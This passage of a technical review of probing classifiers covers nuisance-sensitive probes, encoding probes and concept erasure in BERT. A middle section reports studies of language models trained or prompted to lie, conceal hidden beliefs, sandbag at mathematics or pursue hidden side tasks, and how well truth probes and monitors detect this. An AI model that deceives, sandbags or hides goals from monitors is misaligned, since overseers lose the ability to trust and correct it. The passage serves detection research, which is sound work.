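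The result for restaurants is less precise than the others because only nine Qwen probes and eight Gemma probes met the strict standard of equivalence, and only 86 pairs of reviews passed both judges. For the wider group of Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best, sensitivity was 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210 human-written edits, compared with 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted pairs. The effect is therefore large with or without the filter, although the filter changes its size.

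### Where the sensitivity comes from

The Amazon reviews show that probes can pick up a nuisance attribute because of how the researcher assembled the training set, even when the attribute isn't associated with sentiment in ordinary language. Negations appear in 64 per cent of negative reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones, while first-person references are about equally common in both (66 and 68 per cent). Yet when Klein imposed the same 90 per cent match on both attributes, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

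Training on data in which the nuisance and target were uncorrelated removed most of the effect. For the most accurate probes, the average shift on biographies and product reviews was then within 0.08 of zero.

On restaurant reviews, Qwen's probes still had sensitivities of 0.02 to 0.28. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out in the average. When Klein ignored the sign of each change, the median rose from 0.07 to 0.25. Synonym swaps, which should change neither opinion, gave 0.06, although they were also smaller edits.

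A probe trained on balanced data can still respond to the nuisance attribute if the concept direction u and the nuisance direction v overlap. If their cosine is 0.7, a nuisance edit moves the activation 0.7 of the way along u, and the line between the centroids has a sensitivity of 0.7 even with balanced training data. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was 0.65 to 0.83. A logistic probe can reduce its sensitivity to the nuisance attribute by tilting away from v. After balanced training, a logistic probe on Qwen had a sensitivity of 0.13.

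### Choosing a probe on the examples where the attributes conflict

Writing and checking edits takes a lot of work, so Klein also tested a selection rule that needs only nuisance labels. The rule selects the probe with the highest AUROC on development examples where T and N disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. With the score T + αN, the gap between positives and negatives on these examples shrinks from 1 to 1 − α, so noise causes more errors when α is large.

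Another option is to include probes trained after erasing the nuisance. Klein estimated the directions in which the nuisance differs within each target class, removed them from the activations and trained a logistic probe on the result. The table shows the nuisance sensitivity of the probe that each rule selected for Qwen, again with a 90 per cent match in training.

| Target / nuisance | Highest ordinary AUROC | Highest AUROC on conflicting examples | Same rule, with erased probes included |
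|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment / food sentiment | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative review / negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negative review / first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In these settings, the rule lowered ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. It doesn't guarantee that the selected probe tracks only the target, though. A food edit still moved the best restaurant probe's score by a third of the class gap. A score equal to −N would also separate the conflicting examples perfectly, even though its only information about the target comes from the correlation with N. The rule also protects only against nuisances that someone has labeled.

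Examples in which a concept and a correlated attribute conflict can show which one a probe follows, without any edits. Klein trained toxicity probes on comments in which toxicity matched mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people 90 per cent of the time. On comments where the two did not match, the most accurate probes had AUROCs of 0.29 to 0.43. They therefore tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Someone using such a probe as a content monitor would not learn this from its overall AUROC, which was above 0.92.

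### Image probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for the same problem in ResNet50, an image classifier, using 148 object concepts such as cars and horses. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe and collected images it wrongly classified as containing the object. They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without the object. The second probe was trained without any examples of the concept, but it detected the concept with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probe. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62.

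The experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as roads in pictures of cars. A probe that uses no spurious features could produce the same result, because examples selected by a probe's score always differ from the others along the probe's direction, whatever that direction represents. In the example of two clouds in 1,000 dimensions, the probe uses only the informative axis, and its false positives are negative examples that noise has pushed across the boundary along that axis. With enough data, a new probe trained to separate these false positives from other negatives would point along the same axis and have the same AUROC of 0.998.

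Replacing the background provides better evidence. The researchers kept the object in each test image and substituted a random background without the concept. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 82.9 per cent on unaltered images to 55.1 per cent on these images, a measure they call hard accuracy. The accuracy of a probe trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63.3 to 59.0 per cent.

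The drop for the ordinary probe suggests that it relies heavily on backgrounds, although pasted images are also unlike anything in its training data. Reporting AUROC as well would have shown whether the new backgrounds merely shifted all the scores in the same direction.

Their segmentation score is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from image positions on the object. This share can be calculated because a linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from each position. The ordinary probe scored 0.16 and the outline-trained probe 0.23. Interpreting these values requires knowing how much of the image the objects cover, since a probe that weighted every position equally would score exactly that share.

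The third metric, augmentation robustness, tests whether the score survives changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image. If a change moves the activation by Δz and the probe direction is the unit vector v, then

R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

A random direction in 1,000 dimensions would average about 0.975 on this metric, because it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change. The ordinary probe scored 0.989 for flipping and 0.938 for new backgrounds. A direction that captured nothing about the concept could score as high, so the metric is useful only alongside evidence that the probe detects the concept.

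### Reconstructing activations from known features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use an encoding probe, which predicts a network's activations from known features instead of predicting a feature from the activations. They measure the share of variance the regression leaves unexplained, then remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much that share rises. The increase is what the removed group contributes beyond the other features.

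Ordinary probes on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer and with all classes weighted equally. Yet speaker identity contributed less to the representation in the encoding analysis, where removing speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did at every layer. The two probe accuracies cannot be compared to judge which feature matters more, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

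Fine-tuning the model to recognise speakers reversed this in the upper layers. Speaker identity then accounted for nearly all the variance that the features could explain, and speech sounds accounted for almost none. An ordinary probe could still detect speech sounds with accuracy well above the baseline.

Shen and colleagues also used the method to test Hewitt and Liang's concern that a part-of-speech probe may succeed by recognising words. In BERT, removing grammatical features from the regression increased the unexplained variance even when word vectors were included. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes grammar beyond what word information explains. However, the control is incomplete because the word vectors predicted part of speech with only 62.8 per cent accuracy, far below what knowing the exact word would allow. The grammatical features may therefore have supplied information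 about word identity that the vectors lacked.

Comparisons between features also depend on how many dimensions each feature has. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the measured contribution of words fell to 57 per cent of its original value, and with ten dimensions to 29 per cent. They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than comparisons between features.

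A feature that explains little variance can still be important to the network. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a feature that explained about 5 per cent of the variance determined one of the network's outputs perfectly. Encoding probes measure variance, so they would rank that feature low.

An encoding probe also cannot separate attributes that never vary independently. In the reasoning data, removing either reasoning type or benchmark from the features while keeping the other would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

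## A truth probe that ranks answers backwards when the model deceives

A nuisance attribute harms a probe most when it matches the label on every training example and contradicts it on every test example. This can happen when a researcher trains a truth probe on situations where a model answers honestly and then uses it where the model lies. The answer the model should give is identical to the truth during training but the opposite of it during deception. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a small game to study this problem.

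### Separating the truth from the answer

In each trial, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial.

In one matched pair of trials, the secret bit is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1. The two prompts differ only in whether the user claims to be an ally or a rival.

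| Label | Definition | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Output letter | 0 if the prescribed letter is the alphabetically earlier of the two, 1 if it is the later | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |

Because the code is random, the output letter is almost uncorrelated with the prescribed answer. A fourth label records the answer the model actually gives.

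Jayabahu made some models deceptive through reinforcement learning that rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and others only by instructing them to lie to rivals. Logistic probes were then trained to predict the secret bit from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Jayabahu trained the ally-fitted probe only on ally trials and the mixed probe on both ally and rival trials, then tested both probes on held-out rival trials.

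### One probe with two names

On ally trials, the prescribed answer is always the secret bit, so the truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are identical. Training a probe on either set of labels is therefore the same calculation and produces the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels *perfect aliasing*. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show whether it tracks truth or the prescribed answer, because the labels agree there too.

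On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. When calculating AUROC, swapping the labels turns every correctly ordered pair into an incorrectly ordered one and vice versa, while ties still count as half. The probe's two scores on rival trials must therefore satisfy

AUROC for prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

This identity holds for any model and any layer. Jayabahu confirmed it in 751 combinations of experiment and layer, where the largest deviation was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The identity doesn't determine which of the two will be high, so this has to be measured.

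### Near zero and perfect on the same activations

The table shows AUROC for truth on rival trials, at each model's final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (mean of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
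| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows never learned to invert the bit. They gave every rival the same bit, which was false about half the time because the secret bit was random. Their ally-fitted probes did not reverse, possibly because such a probe responds partly to the truth and partly to the answer the model is about to give. If that answer never changes, it can't affect the ranking, and only the response to the truth remains. Jayabahu did not compare the prescribed and actual answers on trials where the model made mistakes, which would test this explanation.

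The reversal also depends on the layer. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC reached 1.000 at earlier layers, then fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. A researcher who probed only the middle of the network would have missed the reversal.

A probe that reversed the model's answer would also score 1.000 on rival trials. It would fail on ally trials, but Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' ally scores. The probe directions are evidence against such a reversal. At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine between the mixed and ally-fitted probes was 0.53 to 0.59, whereas reversing the ally-fitted probe would give −1.

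### Two perfect probes that disagree

Probes that are equally good on ally trials can give opposite results on rival trials. For example, suppose a probe's score is a × truth + b × answer, with both features coded as 0 or 1. On ally trials the features are equal, so the score is (a + b) × truth. On rival trials the answer is 1 − truth, so the score is b + (a − b) × truth.

Scores on ally trials therefore depend only on the sum of the weights, while the ranking of rival trials depends only on the difference between the weights. A probe with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the same ally scores as one with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the scores also contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, both probes are almost perfectly accurate on ally trials, but their AUROCs for truth on rival trials are 0.92 and 0.08.

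Jayabahu found a similar pair of probes in Llama-3.1-8B without training the model. The model replied with the bit itself instead of a coded letter, and Jayabahu varied only the wording of the instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and used it unchanged for the other 14 instructions. Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each instruction.

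On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Under the most forceful instruction, both probes were 100 per cent accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same set of rival trials under that instruction, the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986.

The frozen probe's direction still ranked the truth almost perfectly. This rules out the simplest version of what the refitted scores alone might suggest, that a forceful instruction makes the model hide the truth. How often the model lied doesn't explain the difference in refitted scores either. It lied to rivals 80.3 and 80.5 per cent of the time under two instructions whose refitted AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.080.

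A frozen probe can do worse than a refitted one. When Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the original game and applied it to a version in which a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Refitted probes reached 1.000 on the same version. Freezing a probe tests whether its original direction still works, while refitting tests whether the new training data produce a direction that works. Researchers comparing prompts or training checkpoints need both tests to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the probe.

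### Does a reversed score mean the model hid the truth?

A score of 0.006 means the probe separates the two values of the bit almost perfectly, but in the wrong order. This is evidence that the information is present, although the probe may be getting it from the model's answer.

If a model replies with the bit itself and always lies to rivals by giving the wrong digit, its final layer must still encode the true bit. The model chooses between the digits 0 and 1 by comparing two linear readouts of that layer, so the difference between those readouts is a linear probe that separates the two values of the bit without error.

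A probe can also have an AUROC of 0.5 when the model still encodes the truth. In the example above, equal weights on truth and answer would cancel on rival trials and produce that score, even if another direction encoded the truth perfectly.

Jayabahu also followed three reinforcement-learning runs of Llama-3.1-8B. The final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals at least 90 per cent of the time, then fell below 0.1. At a middle layer, a probe still classified the truth on rival trials with 86 to 100 per cent accuracy at every checkpoint, so the final-layer drop does not by itself show that the model suddenly learned to conceal the truth.

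Other studies have found scores below chance. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.374 for prompted deception. In a lie-detection contest run by EleutherAI, a research group, each of the five linear probes reversed significantly on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Jayabahu does not claim that perfect aliasing caused these failures.

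Many deception probes have a related problem. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) popularised training on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, where the label records which instruction the model received. If both instructions are equally common and the deceptive one asks for a lie, that label agrees with whether the model actually lied in a share

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

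of cases. A fully obedient model gives a share of 1, so nothing in the data distinguishes being told to lie from lying. For Gemma-2-9B, averaged over five wordings, the lying rates were 12.1 and 85.0 per cent, and the share was 0.865. Jayabahu trained probes on four wordings and tested whether they could tell lies from truthful answers under the fifth. Only two of the five tests had enough examples of both, and their final-layer AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

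### What the mixed probe leaves open

The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted probe had about 350. Without a comparison at equal size, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, although more ally trials would not have removed the ambiguity. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that no one has caught lying.

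A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. The mixed probe can decode the bit by layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B, so it may be detecting information retained from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out or believes.

To address this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that require an inference. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0, but the prompt doesn't contain that answer. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which suggests that it wasn't reading a copied token. This model lied on only 54.5 per cent of rival trials and answered allies correctly 73.3 per cent of the time. The probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC between 0.374 and 0.551, far from the near-zero scores in the original game. Reinforcement learning failed in three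 attempts to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit.

There is only weak evidence that the models use the mixed probe's direction. Adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma at layer 32 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. On the instructed Gemma, the ally-fitted direction had a much larger effect than the mixed one, even though the ally-fitted direction detected truth less well. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) found a similar gap between reading truth from a direction and changing answers with it.

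### Models trained to conceal a belief

The probe in Jayabahu's game predicts a fact in the prompt, so its score is not a lie-detection rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors directly. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false in that context.

The researchers first prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggested it knew the answer. Two of their four detectors were activation probes. One followed Apollo Research's method, and the other, Did-You-Lie, used the activation at the point where the model answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied. The third detector used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers to unrelated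 questions, and the fourth was a language model that judged the written reasoning. All four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detector performance of 0.41 to 0.71.

They then trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour. One believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but denied knowing the user's gender. To verify that the organisms held such beliefs, the researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the belief. They also gave some organisms new tasks where the belief was relevant. One pair of gender organisms acted on it in 60 per cent of cases on average, and the other pair in 78 per cent.

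| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

*Medians for prompted lies and trained organisms on the same base models. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly.*

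The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. Part of the failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. They also found a threshold error in Apollo Research's released code. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

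Fine-tuning was not the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model that hadn't been fine-tuned to behave like the gender organisms, the Apollo-style probe was still near chance in balanced accuracy, so it seems to handle this kind of lie poorly. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which makes fine-tuning a more likely cause of its decline. But they trained new probes for every organism. Without a frozen probe for comparison, we can't tell whether fine-tuning changed how the model represents lying or only which direction the probe learned.

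The judge that read the written reasoning did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Stronger detection with a larger training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports better results. It targets knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The UK study uses a similar definition. Neither definition covers statements that are true but misleading, and Anthropic points out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

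The main difference is in the training data. Most of FAR.AI's 163,016 transcripts contain evidence that settles whether the last statement is false, so the researchers could label them without investigating a particular model's beliefs. About three quarters add a follow-up question to an existing conversation, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The reply can be honest or deceptive whether or not the first answer was honest, so neither the first answer's honesty nor the word "yes" determines the label. Including examples where the candidate labels disagree addresses the same problem as Jayabahu's mixed training.

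Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't and compared the probe's scores for "no" and "yes". Their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena, while the best monitors that read only the agent's actions had 0.977 and 0.976. Those monitors couldn't see the system prompt, whereas the probes read activations that the system prompt could influence.

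They also tested eight organisms that denied having a hidden goal, seven of them from the UK study. A probe that reads several layers and tokens reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on two with hidden beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform at mathematics. The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 in the UK study. The two studies used different questions and filtered the answers differently, so the gap does not measure how much the new probes improved detection. A simpler method, which compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie, had a median of 0.913.

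The researchers argue that the mathematics organism may not have believed it had a hidden goal when it denied having one. In support, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. If the organism did not believe it had the goal, the low score was correct. The original denials were then not lies under either study's definition, so they could not test whether the probe misses lies.

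## Removing grammatical information from BERT, and the limits of removal tests

Jayabahu's mixed probe decoded the secret bit almost perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction hardly changed the model's answers. Amnesic probing instead deletes the decodable information and tests whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran the first systematic test of this kind in *Amnesic Probing*, on grammatical properties in BERT.

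### Projecting out one probe after another

Their removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a property with two classes, it works like this:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations and scale its weights to a unit vector w.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: x ← x − (w·x)w. The probe now gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations.
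4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most frequent label.

With more than two classes, a linear probe has one weight vector per class, and each round removes all of them. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the newest probe's accuracy came within one percentage point of the majority baseline.

One round of removal is rarely enough. In task A of the earlier two-axis example, the best probe relies mostly on the less noisy axis and has an AUROC of 0.93. Removing its direction leaves some of the difference between the classes, so a new probe still reaches 0.66. A second round removes the rest of the difference, but it also deletes the only remaining dimension, along with anything else the activation contained.

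### Random directions and restored labels

Any large edit might harm a model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first removes as many random directions as INLP does. If this harms predictions as much as INLP, the harm may come from deleting dimensions in general rather than from losing the property.

The second control tests intervention specificity, or how well the edit preserves other properties. The researchers appended a vector encoding the property's true label to each edited activation and retrained the part of the model after the edit. If accuracy does not recover, INLP must have removed something besides the property. Recovery is weaker evidence that the edit was specific, because the label can compensate for other losses. Appending labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when the activations were unedited.

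In the main experiment, the researchers gave BERT sentences without hiding any words, edited the last layer's activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the word at each position. BERT was right 94 per cent of the time before any edit.

| Property | Probe accuracy (baseline) | Directions removed | After INLP | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
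| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

*The last three columns give word-prediction accuracy in per cent.*

Probes detected the start and end of phrases with accuracy about 25 points above the baseline, yet removing either property slightly improved word prediction. Probes for dependency labels were less accurate, but removing them left BERT almost unable to predict words. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09, although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

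These figures do not show the properties' relative importance, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, because INLP removed 738 directions in one case and 22 in another. The result for phrase boundaries also applies only to the last layer with every word visible. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The damage was greatest when they edited middle layers, so BERT may use phrase boundaries before the last layer.

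The pattern of errors is better evidence than the overall loss. With the word hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, while random removal left it at 72.9. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example predicting "rotate" instead of "and". One would expect such errors if the model had lost information about which part of speech belonged in the gap.

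### A control that erased the whole activation

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal reduced word-prediction accuracy more than INLP did. For dependency labels, word-prediction accuracy was 4.7 per cent after random removal and 8.7 per cent after INLP. For fine-grained part of speech, the figures were 4.9 and 14.6 per cent. They conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link for either property.

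The number of dimensions probably explains this. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the INLP direction count for dependency labels in this replication was 779. That many random directions span the entire space, so the control erased everything. BERT would then predict the same word every time, which is presumably right 4.67 per cent of the time. The original study reported exactly 4.67 per cent for both INLP and its control in a masked experiment that removed 820 directions.

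INLP's directions overlap, so it removes less than their number suggests. In one masked run of the replication, 738 directions lowered the number of independent dimensions by only 425. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so the control removed far more than INLP, which it was supposed to match. The comparison therefore leaves open whether INLP's effect is better than random. It still shows that INLP is a poor tool for properties with many classes, because INLP leaves so little of the activation intact.

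### LEACE and equal averages

Other methods remove much less. For each class, mean projection computes the direction from the average of all other examples to the class average, then projects out these directions once. In the two-axis example, that direction is (1, 1), and removing it leaves no difference between the classes.

This works because, as Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE*, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, on any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. This generalises the earlier point about logistic probes on the reasoning benchmarks. If the average activations are equal, the classifier's average score is the same for every class. Its average convex loss on each class is at least the loss at that average score, so always guessing that score does at least as well.

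LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class averages equal with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all edits of the form Ax + b that make the class averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a concept with two classes, it removes at most one direction. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and a probe could still beat the majority baseline.

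Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested all three methods on the same task, with an initial accuracy of 94.1 per cent.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

*Word-prediction accuracy in per cent after removal.*

Removing the same number of directions as mean projection or LEACE, but choosing them at random, left accuracy at 93.7 per cent or higher in every case. BERT's last layer therefore seems to supply part-of-speech information that word prediction depends on, but removing the fine-grained tags with these methods lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points, compared with about 80 with INLP.

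### What can survive LEACE

LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy or AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples informatively when the class averages are equal. Suppose negative examples always score 0, while positive ones score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so LEACE changes nothing and logistic regression learns nothing. Yet the AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95 per cent of a balanced dataset correctly.

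Nonlinear information can also survive. In the earlier exclusive-or pattern, the two classes already have the same average, so LEACE leaves the four clusters where they are and a nearest-neighbour rule can still tell the classes apart. The later layers of a network are nonlinear and could use such a pattern. Erasure methods built against particular nonlinear classifiers tend not to work against others. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

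Elazar and colleagues found signs of such recovery after INLP. When they removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Some of the recovery may have come from BERT's special sentence markers, which they did not edit.

Belrose and colleagues used "concept scrubbing" to prevent later layers from restoring the concept. They applied LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that already reflected the earlier edits. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Another method that also makes the average activations for each part of speech equal raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods remove the same linear information, so the extra loss must come from damage to something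 else.

LEACE probably causes such damage too. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from Pythia-12B raised its loss to 3.20 bits per byte, worse than the 2.66 of a model that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech alone should not make a language model worse than one that ignores context.

### Removing a property that correlates with another

A removal method can also remove the wrong property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe trained to maximise its margin can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature classifies every example correctly.

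Suppose an activation has one coordinate for gender and one for profession. In the hard examples, both are 1 or both are −1. In the easy examples, gender is 3 and profession is −1, or gender is −3 and profession is 1. A gender probe that ignores profession and one that weights the two coordinates equally both make no errors, but the first has a smallest margin of 1 and the second has a smallest margin of 1.41, so training favours the second. Projecting out the second probe's direction moves every hard example to (0, 0). A profession classifier that never used gender can then no longer distinguish the professions in those examples.

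Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They built classifiers that did not use a concept by training them only on examples with one value of that concept, then ran INLP to remove the concept. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing could wrongly conclude from this drop that the classifier relied on negation.

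Elazar and colleagues' controls would not reliably detect this. Random directions seldom coincide with the feature the task needs, so removing them would barely lower accuracy. Restoring the concept's label might also bring accuracy back only because the label correlates with the answer. If gender matches profession in 80 per cent of examples, the gender label alone can be used to predict profession correctly 80 per cent of the time.

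LEACE has the same problem. If the two genders differ in their average profession coordinate, LEACE has to remove that difference as well. As with probes, the remedy is data in which the two properties vary independently.

### Removing the answer without changing it

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where the relevant properties were known. The model has to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in one noun phrase. For example, "She owns a dog" implies "She owns an animal", but "She doesn't own a dog" doesn't imply "She doesn't own an animal". The right answer depends on how the two noun phrases are related and on whether the context preserves or reverses the inference.

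In one RoBERTa model, probes detected these properties with 80.6 and 87.7 per cent accuracy. INLP lowered both figures to about 40 per cent, but the model's accuracy on the task stayed within 0.1 points of its original 79.8 per cent. Using INLP to remove the correct answer itself lowered probe accuracy from 78.1 to 40.6 per cent, but task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In a second RoBERTa model, removing the answer lowered task accuracy by 16.5 points, so the failure did not occur in both models.

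Rozanova and colleagues say that the part of the model after the edit is linear, but that cannot be right if INLP worked, because the classifier would then be a linear probe that could recover the answer about 78 per cent of the time. In the standard implementation, RoBERTa's classification head has a nonlinear hidden layer, so it may have used information that linear probes cannot detect.

Removing a few random directions did not affect task accuracy either. By Elazar and colleagues' reasoning, a targeted removal that does no more harm than a random one provides no evidence that the model uses the property. It also provides little evidence that the model doesn't use it, since here even removing the answer barely changed accuracy. When random removal does no harm, a large effect from targeted removal is more convincing, but a null result is no easier to interpret. The same caution applies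 to phrase boundaries in BERT, for which INLP removed only 22 and 36 directions.

The researchers also ran the reverse test, which they call mnestic probing, keeping only the directions that INLP had found and deleting the rest. Accuracy rose much faster with directions for the answer than with random ones, but as few as three random dimensions sometimes matched the full model. This much redundancy would explain why deleting a few directions has so little effect.

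### Completeness and specificity

Most removal studies check whether a probe can still recover the target property, but few measure what else has changed. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both for six interventions on BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* BERT had to predict a hidden verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The interventions were meant to alter the grammatical number of the subject (*boy*, singular) without affecting that of the noun just before the verb (*keys*, plural).

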